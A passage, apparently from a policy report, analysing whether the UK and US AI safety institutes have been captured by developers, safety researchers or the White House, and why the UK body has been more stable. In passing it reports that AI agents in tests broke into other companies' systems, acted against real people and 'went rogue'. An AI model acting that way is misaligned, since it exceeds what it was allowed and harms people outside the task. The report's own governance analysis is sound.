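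Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, would be harder to detect, because it would mostly affect what the institutes don't test. It would be easier to detect if outsiders with different backgrounds could propose tests and see why an institute refused them. A ban on hiring anyone who has worked for a developer would work too, but an institute would lose many of the people who know how to test these models.

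### Staff and computing as gifts

Money for the Alignment Project goes to outside researchers, which keeps it at some distance from the evaluations. Anthropic's offer to the US government in June 2026 is much more closely tied to them. When the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company promised expanded early access, "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators before a release.

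The computing worries me less than it might, since a company can't easily use a machine to change a tester's opinion.

The company's own engineers can save the testers weeks by explaining how to run the model properly. But they can also steer the testers away from tests that would be awkward for the company, perhaps without meaning to, and they will learn what the government is looking for.

Anthropic may have offered help because it had to, since the government had just forced it to suspend both models, so it would be odd to call the offer a straightforward attempt at capture. The arrangement could still create dependence later, regardless of who first wanted it, if the institute's budget stays small and its staff come to rely on borrowed machines.

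The same announcement shows how a developer can use official contact as an endorsement. Anthropic wrote that researchers from the US institute had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, and the company would be taking a risk if it misreported a government agency. But the government had stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments that month, so readers heard the praise from the company that benefited from it and did not see the tests.

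### Interviews with policy experts

Few researchers have studied industry capture in AI policy directly. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States. The interviews covered what outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. The right-hand column applies their answers to the institutes.

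| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 | Possible form in an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Developers' views decide which risks seem worth testing. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby for voluntary tests in place of a law. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund the researchers whom the institute consults. |
| Information management | 9 | Developers control what the testers see. |
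| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Staff defer to famous people at the companies. |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape press coverage of test results. |

These figures count how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it worked, and with only 17 experts the difference between 10 and 9 is meaningless. The interviews also covered American AI policy in general, at a time when the institutes were very new. The figures are therefore useful mainly for deciding which channels to investigate. Most experts named agenda-setting, which is one of the hardest kinds of influence to detect in an institute that keeps its test plans secret.

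In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six ways of governing AI, including UK AISI, on six qualities such as accountability and resilience. The arrangements for the most capable systems tended to have more serious problems. But Rost made all 36 ratings alone and warns that the sample can't show whether very capable AI is harder to oversee or the bodies that oversee it have weaker designs. Capture is similarly hard to identify, because an institute with a weak design can produce the same disappointing results as one that a company controls.

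### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Critics also say the institutes' agenda is set by researchers and donors who worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some are also longtermists, who believe that protecting the long-term future should be a top priority.

In March 2024, before the US institute had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. At least two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that the Commerce Secretary had chosen him and that the hiring had been rushed. Staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had said publicly that he saw perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover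 in which many or most people died.

The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, in April. His defenders could point to his technical record. He had helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences that most developers now use, and had founded the non-profit from which METR grew. Few candidates had as much experience of testing models for dangerous abilities. Either a high or a low estimate of the danger might bias an appointee's judgement, and a rule against strong opinions would exclude many of the field's best-known researchers.

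The report is evidence that some people at NIST objected, but it doesn't show how many, and no mass resignation followed. It also came before Christiano had made any decisions at the institute, so the objectors could only predict bias. To show capture, critics would need evidence that he chose or distorted tests against the institute's public purpose. That year the institute tested o1 on biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development. A national security official with no interest in effective altruism might easily have chosen the same areas.

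In mid-2026 Christiano was still head of AI safety, under an administration that had removed "safety" from the institute's name. Transformer counted the institute's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. The outlet is not neutral, because it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds a great deal of AI safety research.

### Bias and other present harms

The wider complaint is that the institutes neglect harm that AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than a hundred organisations and individuals signed an open letter arguing that the summit gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to the workers and communities that AI was already affecting. Araujo and colleagues report the same criticism of the first institutes, as well as the criticism that they might neglect innovation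 and national competitiveness.

They reply that AI affects so many fields that the agencies for each field will usually handle its effects better. NIST, for instance, had published guidance on bias in AI before the US institute existed. But they argue that advanced models still need a body of their own, because the models change so fast and governments have so much catching up to do. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but the division works only if the other agencies have the staff and powers to do their share, and a regulator with two AI specialists can do little for someone whom a hiring program has rejected unfairly.

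The research community certainly influenced the institutes. Its members helped develop tests for dangerous abilities before governments did, and the institutes hired some of those people. But the institutes' agenda is not clear evidence of capture, because governments also adopted it publicly. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with the problem of controlling AI systems. They also mentioned disinformation, so their idea of frontier risk was a little wider than weapons and loss of control.

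British ministers later narrowed the agenda. When they renamed UK AISI in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can reasonably call this a bad decision, but an elected government made it openly. To call it capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, they would have to show that the research community deliberately caused it, and national security concerns explain it at least as well.

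Alignment research gives the critics a better case, because the idea that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended came largely from this community. UK AISI now runs a grants programme on the subject and studies it in-house. One sign of capture by researchers was that staff pursue their favourite problems while the officials who use the results ask for something else. Here the officials seem to want the work. In the Lords in June 2026, the minister singled out alignment as something the government was "supporting in particular". A month later, agents in UK AISI's own test acted against real people, which made the problem look much less speculative.

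The other sign of capture was a small network that supplies most of the staff, advisers and grant winners. The Alignment Project's advisers include the head of Redwood Research, a well-known member of that network, but also university professors. Its 60 grants went partly to economists and physicists from outside the usual AI safety groups. Staffing is harder to judge because the institute doesn't publish where all its employees worked before or who paid for their earlier research. If the same few funders had supported most of them, that would not prove capture, but it would be a good reason to ask people from other fields to review the list of risks the institute tests for.

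## Has the White House captured the US institute?

The Trump administration has changed the US institute more than developers or safety researchers have. Since early 2025 it has renamed the institute twice, removed a director, limited its publications and brought its managers closer to the White House. An elected government is entitled to do most of this. These changes amount to capture only if the administration uses the institute to benefit one group while claiming to serve the public.

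### A new mission

The pressure began soon after President Trump returned to office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees, most of whom are new to a federal job. The institute was then about 15 months old, so many of its staff were probably on probation. They were also not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

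In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In a statement published by the US Department of Commerce, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the testing programme changed less than this language suggests. Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it had already tested OpenAI's o1 on biology and cyber attack six months earlier. Lutnick did not mention the danger of people losing control of AI systems, one of the original reasons for creating such institutes.

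Lutnick also limited the institute's leading role to "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities. The institute was to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on the rest. This wording attracted little attention in 2025, but it matters for judging what the institute lost a year later.

### Four days in April

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as the institute's director in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

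The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Neither account includes any complaint about Burns's ability. Fall, his replacement, was also well qualified, though in a different way, having directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The administration could reasonably have argued that someone who had just left Anthropic should not judge the models of Anthropic and its competitors, even though Burns had given up his shares, but officials do not seem to have said so publicly.

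Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the date is right, the White House had a formal role in running the institute before most of that summer's disputes, and the Commerce Secretary had offered it.

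In May the Commerce Department took down its web page on the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, and there is no sign that the agreements ended.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave three bodies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (*New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott). They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

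These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers in the voluntary scheme give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they share it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners get early access so they can strengthen their defences.

A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the officials whom the agencies consult. This gave the institute an indirect voice, but the main work went elsewhere.

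There is a good security case for that choice. The NSA knows how foreign hackers operate and can compare a model's abilities with secret methods. Developers would also find it harder to train their models on a classified benchmark. And a detailed public account of what an unreleased American model can do would help a foreign intelligence service decide whether the model was worth stealing.

Even a critic accepted much of this. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wanted the NSA and the institute to work together.

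The institute lost less than it may seem. Its mission since 2025 had covered unclassified evaluations, so Trump's order mostly gave other agencies work that the institute did not lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity. The new benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the institute could still work on biological and chemical risks. However, its agreements of May 2026 had just allowed for classified testing, and hacking was the subject ministers and companies most wanted answers about that summer.

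### The pause in publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal described this as a pause while the government put the order into effect.

That reason would justify a pause of about two months. On 3 August, two days after the 60 days ran out, a White House official said the voluntary tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). There was plenty of public interest in the details, because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. But the White House had not released the framework, its metrics or a starting date (Wang,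 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In November, the Associated Press story on ABC News still reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

That description is slightly too strong, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both appeared after the pause began. These exceptions also weaken the security explanation, because the Kimi K3 report covered hacking, probably the most sensitive subject of all, and compared the Chinese model with American ones. The administration's defenders can fairly reply that outsiders can download Kimi K3 and test it themselves, whereas a report on an unreleased American model would reveal something new. UK AISI could also have published the joint results alone. But the defenders' reply does not apply to American models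 already on sale, which foreign governments can also test.

In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, pointed to a different gap, saying the institute had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study whether such models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Those results seem unlikely to help a hacker. There may be an ordinary explanation, since the Kimi K3 report was preliminary and came out only a week after the model, but nobody in the administration appears to have given one.

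Budd objected on more practical grounds, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied it to Lutnick, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

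### Who took Fable and Mythos offline?

The institute's small part in the year's biggest decision about AI models is better evidence of weakness than of capture. Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as in effect a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers. This was a clear reversal for Lutnick, who had complained a year earlier about regulation in the name of national security.

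The institute had tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, neither seems to have made much difference to the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico had named seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, and none of them worked at the institute. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday.

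Another part of the Commerce Department handles export controls, so the institute would not be expected to make this decision, but its evidence could have informed it. The institute's main work was to measure such models, yet according to Transformer it was peripheral both to this decision and to the later one to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The pause in publication made the problem worse for outsiders. The public could read UK AISI's findings on Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic included them in its safety document, but not the American test of a model that the American government had forced off the market. When the government lifted the controls later in June, outsiders could not use the institute's evidence to judge either the decision to impose them or the decision to lift them.

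The White House was also divided. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had responded too slowly. Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for terms the industry would like better. Anyone who claims the White House captured the institute has to specify which of these people did so and what they wanted from it.

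### An acting director

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking the post. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in April the department announced him simply as the institute's next director. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, though the evidence is much stronger for Burns.

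Arvind Raman took over as acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its head only two weeks earlier, so he was also learning to run that agency. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director for the institute "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press found that Raman was still acting director, and no permanent appointment appears to have followed by early December.

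The autumn change of name to CAISSI is weak evidence about the institute in particular, because Trump's order on "super intelligence" applied across the government. NIST had retitled even its old web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, the day after he signed the order.

The change in reporting line is more important. On 12 October Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later described an informal arrangement in which the institute's officials report to a White House office while the institute remains part of the Commerce Department.

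Above them, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar to coordinate federal work on the technology. He had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). As of December 2026, a NIST director formally leads the institute part-time, two White House officials have much of the practical control, and Clayton coordinates the policy it serves.

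The institute's staff have nevertheless kept working. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the institute had agreements with five leading developers. Transformer's sources said in the summer that testing and research were continuing as before. On 24 November the institute published a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. A government that wanted to stop research on dangerous abilities would probably not let its own testers publish a guide to measuring them.

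### Lawful direction or capture?

The institute exists by executive decision, and no law defines its task. The president and the Commerce Secretary can therefore change its mission, choose its director and tell it what to publish. McCubbins, Weingast and Noll would have predicted roughly this for an agency without legal protection.

Whether the government acted openly is a more useful test of capture than whether it acted legally, because a government can misuse powers it lawfully holds. Voters and legislators can more easily dispute a change of purpose that is made publicly than one they learn about from anonymous officials.

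| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name and mission | Innovation and national security |
| April 2026 | Fall in place of Burns | A different direction |
| May 2026 | Removal of the page on new agreements | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Cyber benchmarking for the Treasury, NSA and CISA | National security, in a published order |
| June 2026 | Pause in published assessments | The new order, according to unnamed sources |
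| July 2026 | Fall's departure | A temporary post, according to an unnamed official |
| October 2026 | Plan to move three officials to the White House | Poor coordination, according to an unnamed official |

The new mission and the executive order easily pass this test. Critics may dislike both, but the administration announced them and publicly gave its reasons. The removal of Burns, the disappearance of the web page and the pause in publication fail it.

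Secrecy alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The pause arguably moved the institute's work away from its public purpose, because hospitals, banks and outside researchers now learn less from it. But officials still receive the findings, and for some threats they are the people who most need them.

The beneficiary is harder to identify. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry, but no reports of altered findings have surfaced. Developers gain when the institute keeps a bad result quiet, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for the pause, and OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Officials may simply have wanted to control when news about dangerous models came out, which would serve their own convenience more than any company's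 profits.

On this evidence, the White House controls the institute, but nobody has shown capture. The export-control episode is in one respect evidence against it, because people capture an agency in order to use it, and in June the president's advisers mostly did without the institute.

The new arrangement might even strengthen the institute. Its defenders told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. That is plausible, since Fall's distance from the people making decisions was part of his problem in June. But closeness would also make it harder for the institute's staff to report results that embarrass the president, and outsiders would be less likely to believe findings in his favor.

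The order of events fits poorly with Guston's theory of boundary organisations, in which an organisation should lose outside scrutiny before it drifts towards politics. Here the political changes came first. Lutnick rewrote the mission a year before the reports stopped, and Burns left two months before they did. The end of publication looks more like a result of political control than its cause, though it may well help that control last.

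### Did rival developers work through the White House?

Burns's removal raises the possibility that competition between developers affected the institute indirectly. A rival of Anthropic had good reason to be nervous about a director who had just left that company. Without the power to choose the director, the rival could still complain to someone in the White House who had it.

Some circumstantial evidence supports such a route. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, and Transformer reports that unnamed business leaders were among those who influenced the export controls. The government's access period also shrank from 90 days to 30 after industry lobbying, though the lobbying may not have been the reason. Companies clearly thought the White House and the Treasury were the offices to approach.

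The evidence fits a quarrel between the government and one company better than a plot by that company's competitors. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use is enough to explain the hostility. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and would lose money if the company failed. Burns had also worked at OpenAI. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon after it had acted against Anthropic, which would be surprising if OpenAI had been directing the campaign. The hostility also varied within the government. According to Mitchell's article on Burns, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

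Such a quarrel harms the institute either way. If a former employer's bad relations with the White House can lose someone the directorship, anyone from an AI developer has to wonder which company will fall out of favour next. The safest candidates are people who have never worked for a developer. Fall and Raman both fit that description, and neither had recent experience of building the models that the institute tests.

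The move towards the White House could also make any future lobbying more effective. A company that wanted to influence a test used to need a contact at the institute, or at least the Commerce Department. If the institute's managers report to the president's advisers, a company that already has access to those advisers could reach the people who run the tests through them. The administration could reduce this risk by recording its contacts with developers about particular evaluations and letting Congress inspect the record.

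### Would a law protect the institute?

Most reform proposals would give the institute a legal basis, increase its funding or move it elsewhere. Congress appropriated $10 million of its roughly $15 million in funding for 2026. The remaining third will run out, because it is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects.

| Proposal | What would change | Last reported position |
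|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A legal basis, funding of $20 million, a study of leaving NIST | House science committee considered it in late June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Funding of $100 million, a place outside NIST, power to license auditors | Discussion draft in summer 2026 |
| House bill on security audits | Compulsory audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department accredits | Proposed in July 2026 |
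| Assessors at federally funded research centres | A second opinion on the NSA's standards | Proposed by a think tank in October 2026 |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the most modest of the bills, would write the institute's existing tasks into law and raise its funding by about a third. Some members of the House science committee wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the institute could do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

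Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the more ambitious Great American AI Act, which would also have overridden some state AI laws. Most Democrats thought this part too broad. Their opposition nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, so the two tried to pass parts of it separately. In July, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits after one of OpenAI's systems went rogue in a test, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills, and any that have not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

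Transformer argues that a legal basis would help insulate the institute from political influence. It would also make the institute harder to abolish. Whether it would have prevented the events of 2026 depends on what the law required. A law that only listed the institute's tasks would not have kept Burns in his job, because the administration could still have replaced him. Nor would it have stopped the pause in June, unless it also required the institute to publish its assessments, or at least send them to Congress, by a fixed date. Such a reporting duty would have done more for the institute's independence than another $5 million. The law could let the institute put sensitive details in a classified annex.

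One reason to move the institute out of NIST is that NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling the public that a profitable product is dangerous. The House committee's bill asks for a study of moving the institute elsewhere in the department or making it a separate agency there. Some lawmakers have instead considered the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. The Department of War would be an odd place for a neutral tester while the department is in dispute with one of the main developers.

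None of these moves would free the institute from the president's influence, since he appoints the head of every department on the list. A move could still help with expertise or computing power. It could also do harm if the institute lost NIST's reputation for careful measurement, which is one reason companies trust it.

### Assessors outside the agencies

The last proposal in the table responds to a weakness in the June order. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides whether a given model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no technical expert outside this process can catch a mistake.

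It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would pick suitable centres to assess the standards, and the security agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal names four candidates: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, where Fall once worked. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are currently unknown.

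The centres have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies concerned. They take no money from developers, because their contracts restrict outside work. An extra review would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days. But the centres would mainly be checking the standards, and they could do much of that before any particular model arrived.

Two of the four candidates belong to universities, so the plan would give academics a larger part in American testing than they have now, though still a limited one, because most colleagues at MIT or Carnegie Mellon could not read the classified work. The centres would be independent of the developers, but they rely on the Defense Department for contracts and would find it hard to object if that department's view of Anthropic ever influenced a standard. Adding an assessor whom Congress appoints, or letting the centres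 report disagreements directly to the relevant committees, would address this better than a second opinion that goes only to the agencies under review.

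## Has the UK institute been more stable, and why?

UK AISI has survived a change of governing party and a further change of prime minister. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, Labour ministers renamed it after winning the 2024 election, and Andy Burnham took over as Labour prime minister in July 2026. The US institute lost its original mission and most of its public reports because of a single change of president. No law protects either body, so something other than legal protection must explain why the UK institute has fared better.

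### From Sunak to Burnham

The institute's purpose has changed less than its names. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and warned that such models could increase cyber and biological threats. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers gave the new body the job of making sure this progress did not surprise the country. They argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

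Security was therefore part of the institute's work well before ministers put it in the name in February 2025. They dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit at the same time, but the AI Security Institute still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. Ministers may also have wanted to please Washington, but the only evidence for that is that the renaming came three days after Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit.

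Burnham has changed the offices around the institute more than the institute itself. He kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and gave him a seat at the cabinet table. He also has a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, in a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that its head is Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director. On 30 November Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair.

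### Which department is it in?

UK AISI's website still describes the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It did so on 30 November, below *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). But the description looks out of date, because Narayan's posts are in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the autumn's main announcements about the institute came from those two departments or the prime minister's office.

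No official statement appears to say which department the institute now belongs to. It could be the business department, whose title now includes science and innovation. The Cabinet Office is more likely, because it announced the institute's new vice-chair and answered journalists' questions about which models the institute had tested, and departments usually speak for their own units. Ministers should be able to clarify this easily. The answer affects which senior official is accountable for the budget and which committee of MPs examines the work.

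### Directors and advisers

Ian Hogarth has chaired the institute since it was a taskforce, but its directors have changed more often. In September 2025, as Transformer first reported, the government appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. A year later Henry de Zoete was director, and by November 2026 he shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

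Jade Leung was for some time the closest link between the institute and the prime minister, as both its chief technology officer and his adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

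Someone who holds both posts can explain a worrying test result to the prime minister without going through several layers of officials. But his adviser on AI also helped to run a body that wanted his attention and money, so he had less independent advice about whether it deserved them. Her new posts keep a looser form of this link, and the government has promised to appoint a new adviser.

### The two institutes compared

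Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the funding of the US institute and more than three times the staff. The funding ratio is about right, since UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or 5.7 times the US institute's $15 million for 2026. A third of the US total is a temporary loan, and without it the ratio is 8.6.

The ratio of British to American staff depends on who is included. In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) put the institute's technical experts at "over a hundred", about three times the 34 evaluation staff that Edaily counted in the United States. Edaily's figure for Britain was 200, which would make the ratio almost six.

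| | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | About $15 million in 2026, including $5 million of a loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical experts, or 200 evaluation staff by Edaily's count | 34 evaluation staff by Edaily's count |
| Leaders | The same chair since 2023, with several directors | Three heads between April and July 2026, the last of them acting |
| Publication | Continues, including findings that embarrass developers | Few assessments since June 2026, all on Chinese models |
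| Route to the head of government | Directors write to the prime minister | Two White House officials help to manage it |
| Power over developers | None | None |

The UK institute's advantage in stability is smallest in the tenure of its directors. At least three people have held the post in three years, which is high turnover for an organisation that depends on trust between its staff and a handful of companies. But there is no public sign that a minister forced any of them out, and Hogarth and Leung were there throughout. In the US, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days.

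The gap in influence between the UK and US institutes is wider. Transformer found that UK AISI contributes to the work of British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, whereas the US institute was peripheral to the export controls on Anthropic's models. But UK AISI's influence here is within government. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute was still testing the model's safeguards, and the institute could not have stopped the release.

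### Why has it fared better?

Money explains some of the difference. A larger institute can lose several experts and still finish its tests, and it can offer researchers enough computing power to make up for lower pay. But a bigger budget would not have kept Burns in his job or prevented the pause in publication. British ministers pay for the institute because they find it useful, so its funding is also partly a result of political support.

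Cross-party support seems a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because the US institute has it too. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that his Conservative predecessor Sunak had founded the UK institute, and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the US, Senator Budd, a Republican, and Representative Khanna, a Democrat, both objected to the limits on their institute's publications. But the US institute lacked the support of the new administration, which associated AI safety with its predecessor and with regulation. Support in a legislature does little to protect an institute if the legislature has passed no law about it.

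Closeness to the head of government can help an institute be heard, but it can also bring the institute under supervision. In Britain, it has let the institute's leaders inform the prime minister. In Washington, the plan to have the institute's officials report to the White House looks more like supervision, because it came after the administration had already limited what they could publish. The British arrangement could also become supervision under a less friendly prime minister, and the institute would have no independent board or statute to protect it.

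Technical reputation seems to give an institute only limited protection. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, as do non-profits around the world. Carpenter's history of American government departments suggests that a good reputation among many different groups makes an agency hard for politicians to overrule. But the US institute also had some of the best technical staff in Washington, and the administration overruled it anyway. It was still very young when the pressure began, so perhaps its reputation had not spread far enough.

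Britain also has no large AI company at the centre of a political quarrel. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American group and is not fighting the British government over military contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI benefits from belonging to neither AI superpower, because it can act as an honest broker. The explanation based on company quarrels fits Burns's removal particularly well, since people attributed it partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer. It fits 2025 badly, because the dismissals of probationary staff and the change of mission came before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic became serious.

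British officials also normally stay when a government changes, while a new American president fills several thousand posts. This difference may help to explain why Britain's 2024 election changed UK AISI so little, but it can't explain the loss of Burns, whom the Trump administration's Commerce Department had chosen.

The most plausible account combines two of these explanations. The US institute suffered in 2025 because the new administration distrusted its purpose, and in 2026 because the administration fell out with one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Neither has happened in Britain.

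### What two countries can show

We can't tell from two cases how much each explanation matters, because nearly every explanation favours Britain. It has more money, friendlier ministers and no domestic quarrel, and we can't remove one of these to see what happens. The comparison is better for ruling out simple claims. An institute can last three years without a statute, as UK AISI has done, and expert staff do not guarantee that it will keep its freedom to publish.

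Comparison with other countries would help separate the explanations. France has a prominent developer in Mistral, and South Korea sponsors national teams that build large models. If their institutes lose staff or stop publishing soon after a government quarrels with a local company, that would support the explanation about domestic developers. If the institutes lose staff mainly when a new party takes power, the incoming government's attitude would seem more important.

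No British government opposed to UK AISI has yet come to power, so nobody knows how the institute would cope with what happened to its US counterpart. Its stability so far could come from the way it is set up, or simply from the fact that ministers have supported it.

### Testing by permission

UK AISI needs the consent of American developers and, as became clear in the autumn of 2026, of the American government too. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported a blunter headline reason, "Because they're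 American companies".

The administration dropped the request after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying the Telegraph's report, said American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Seventeen days is long enough for a developer to finish testing and release a model, and British ministers had no legal means of ending the delay.

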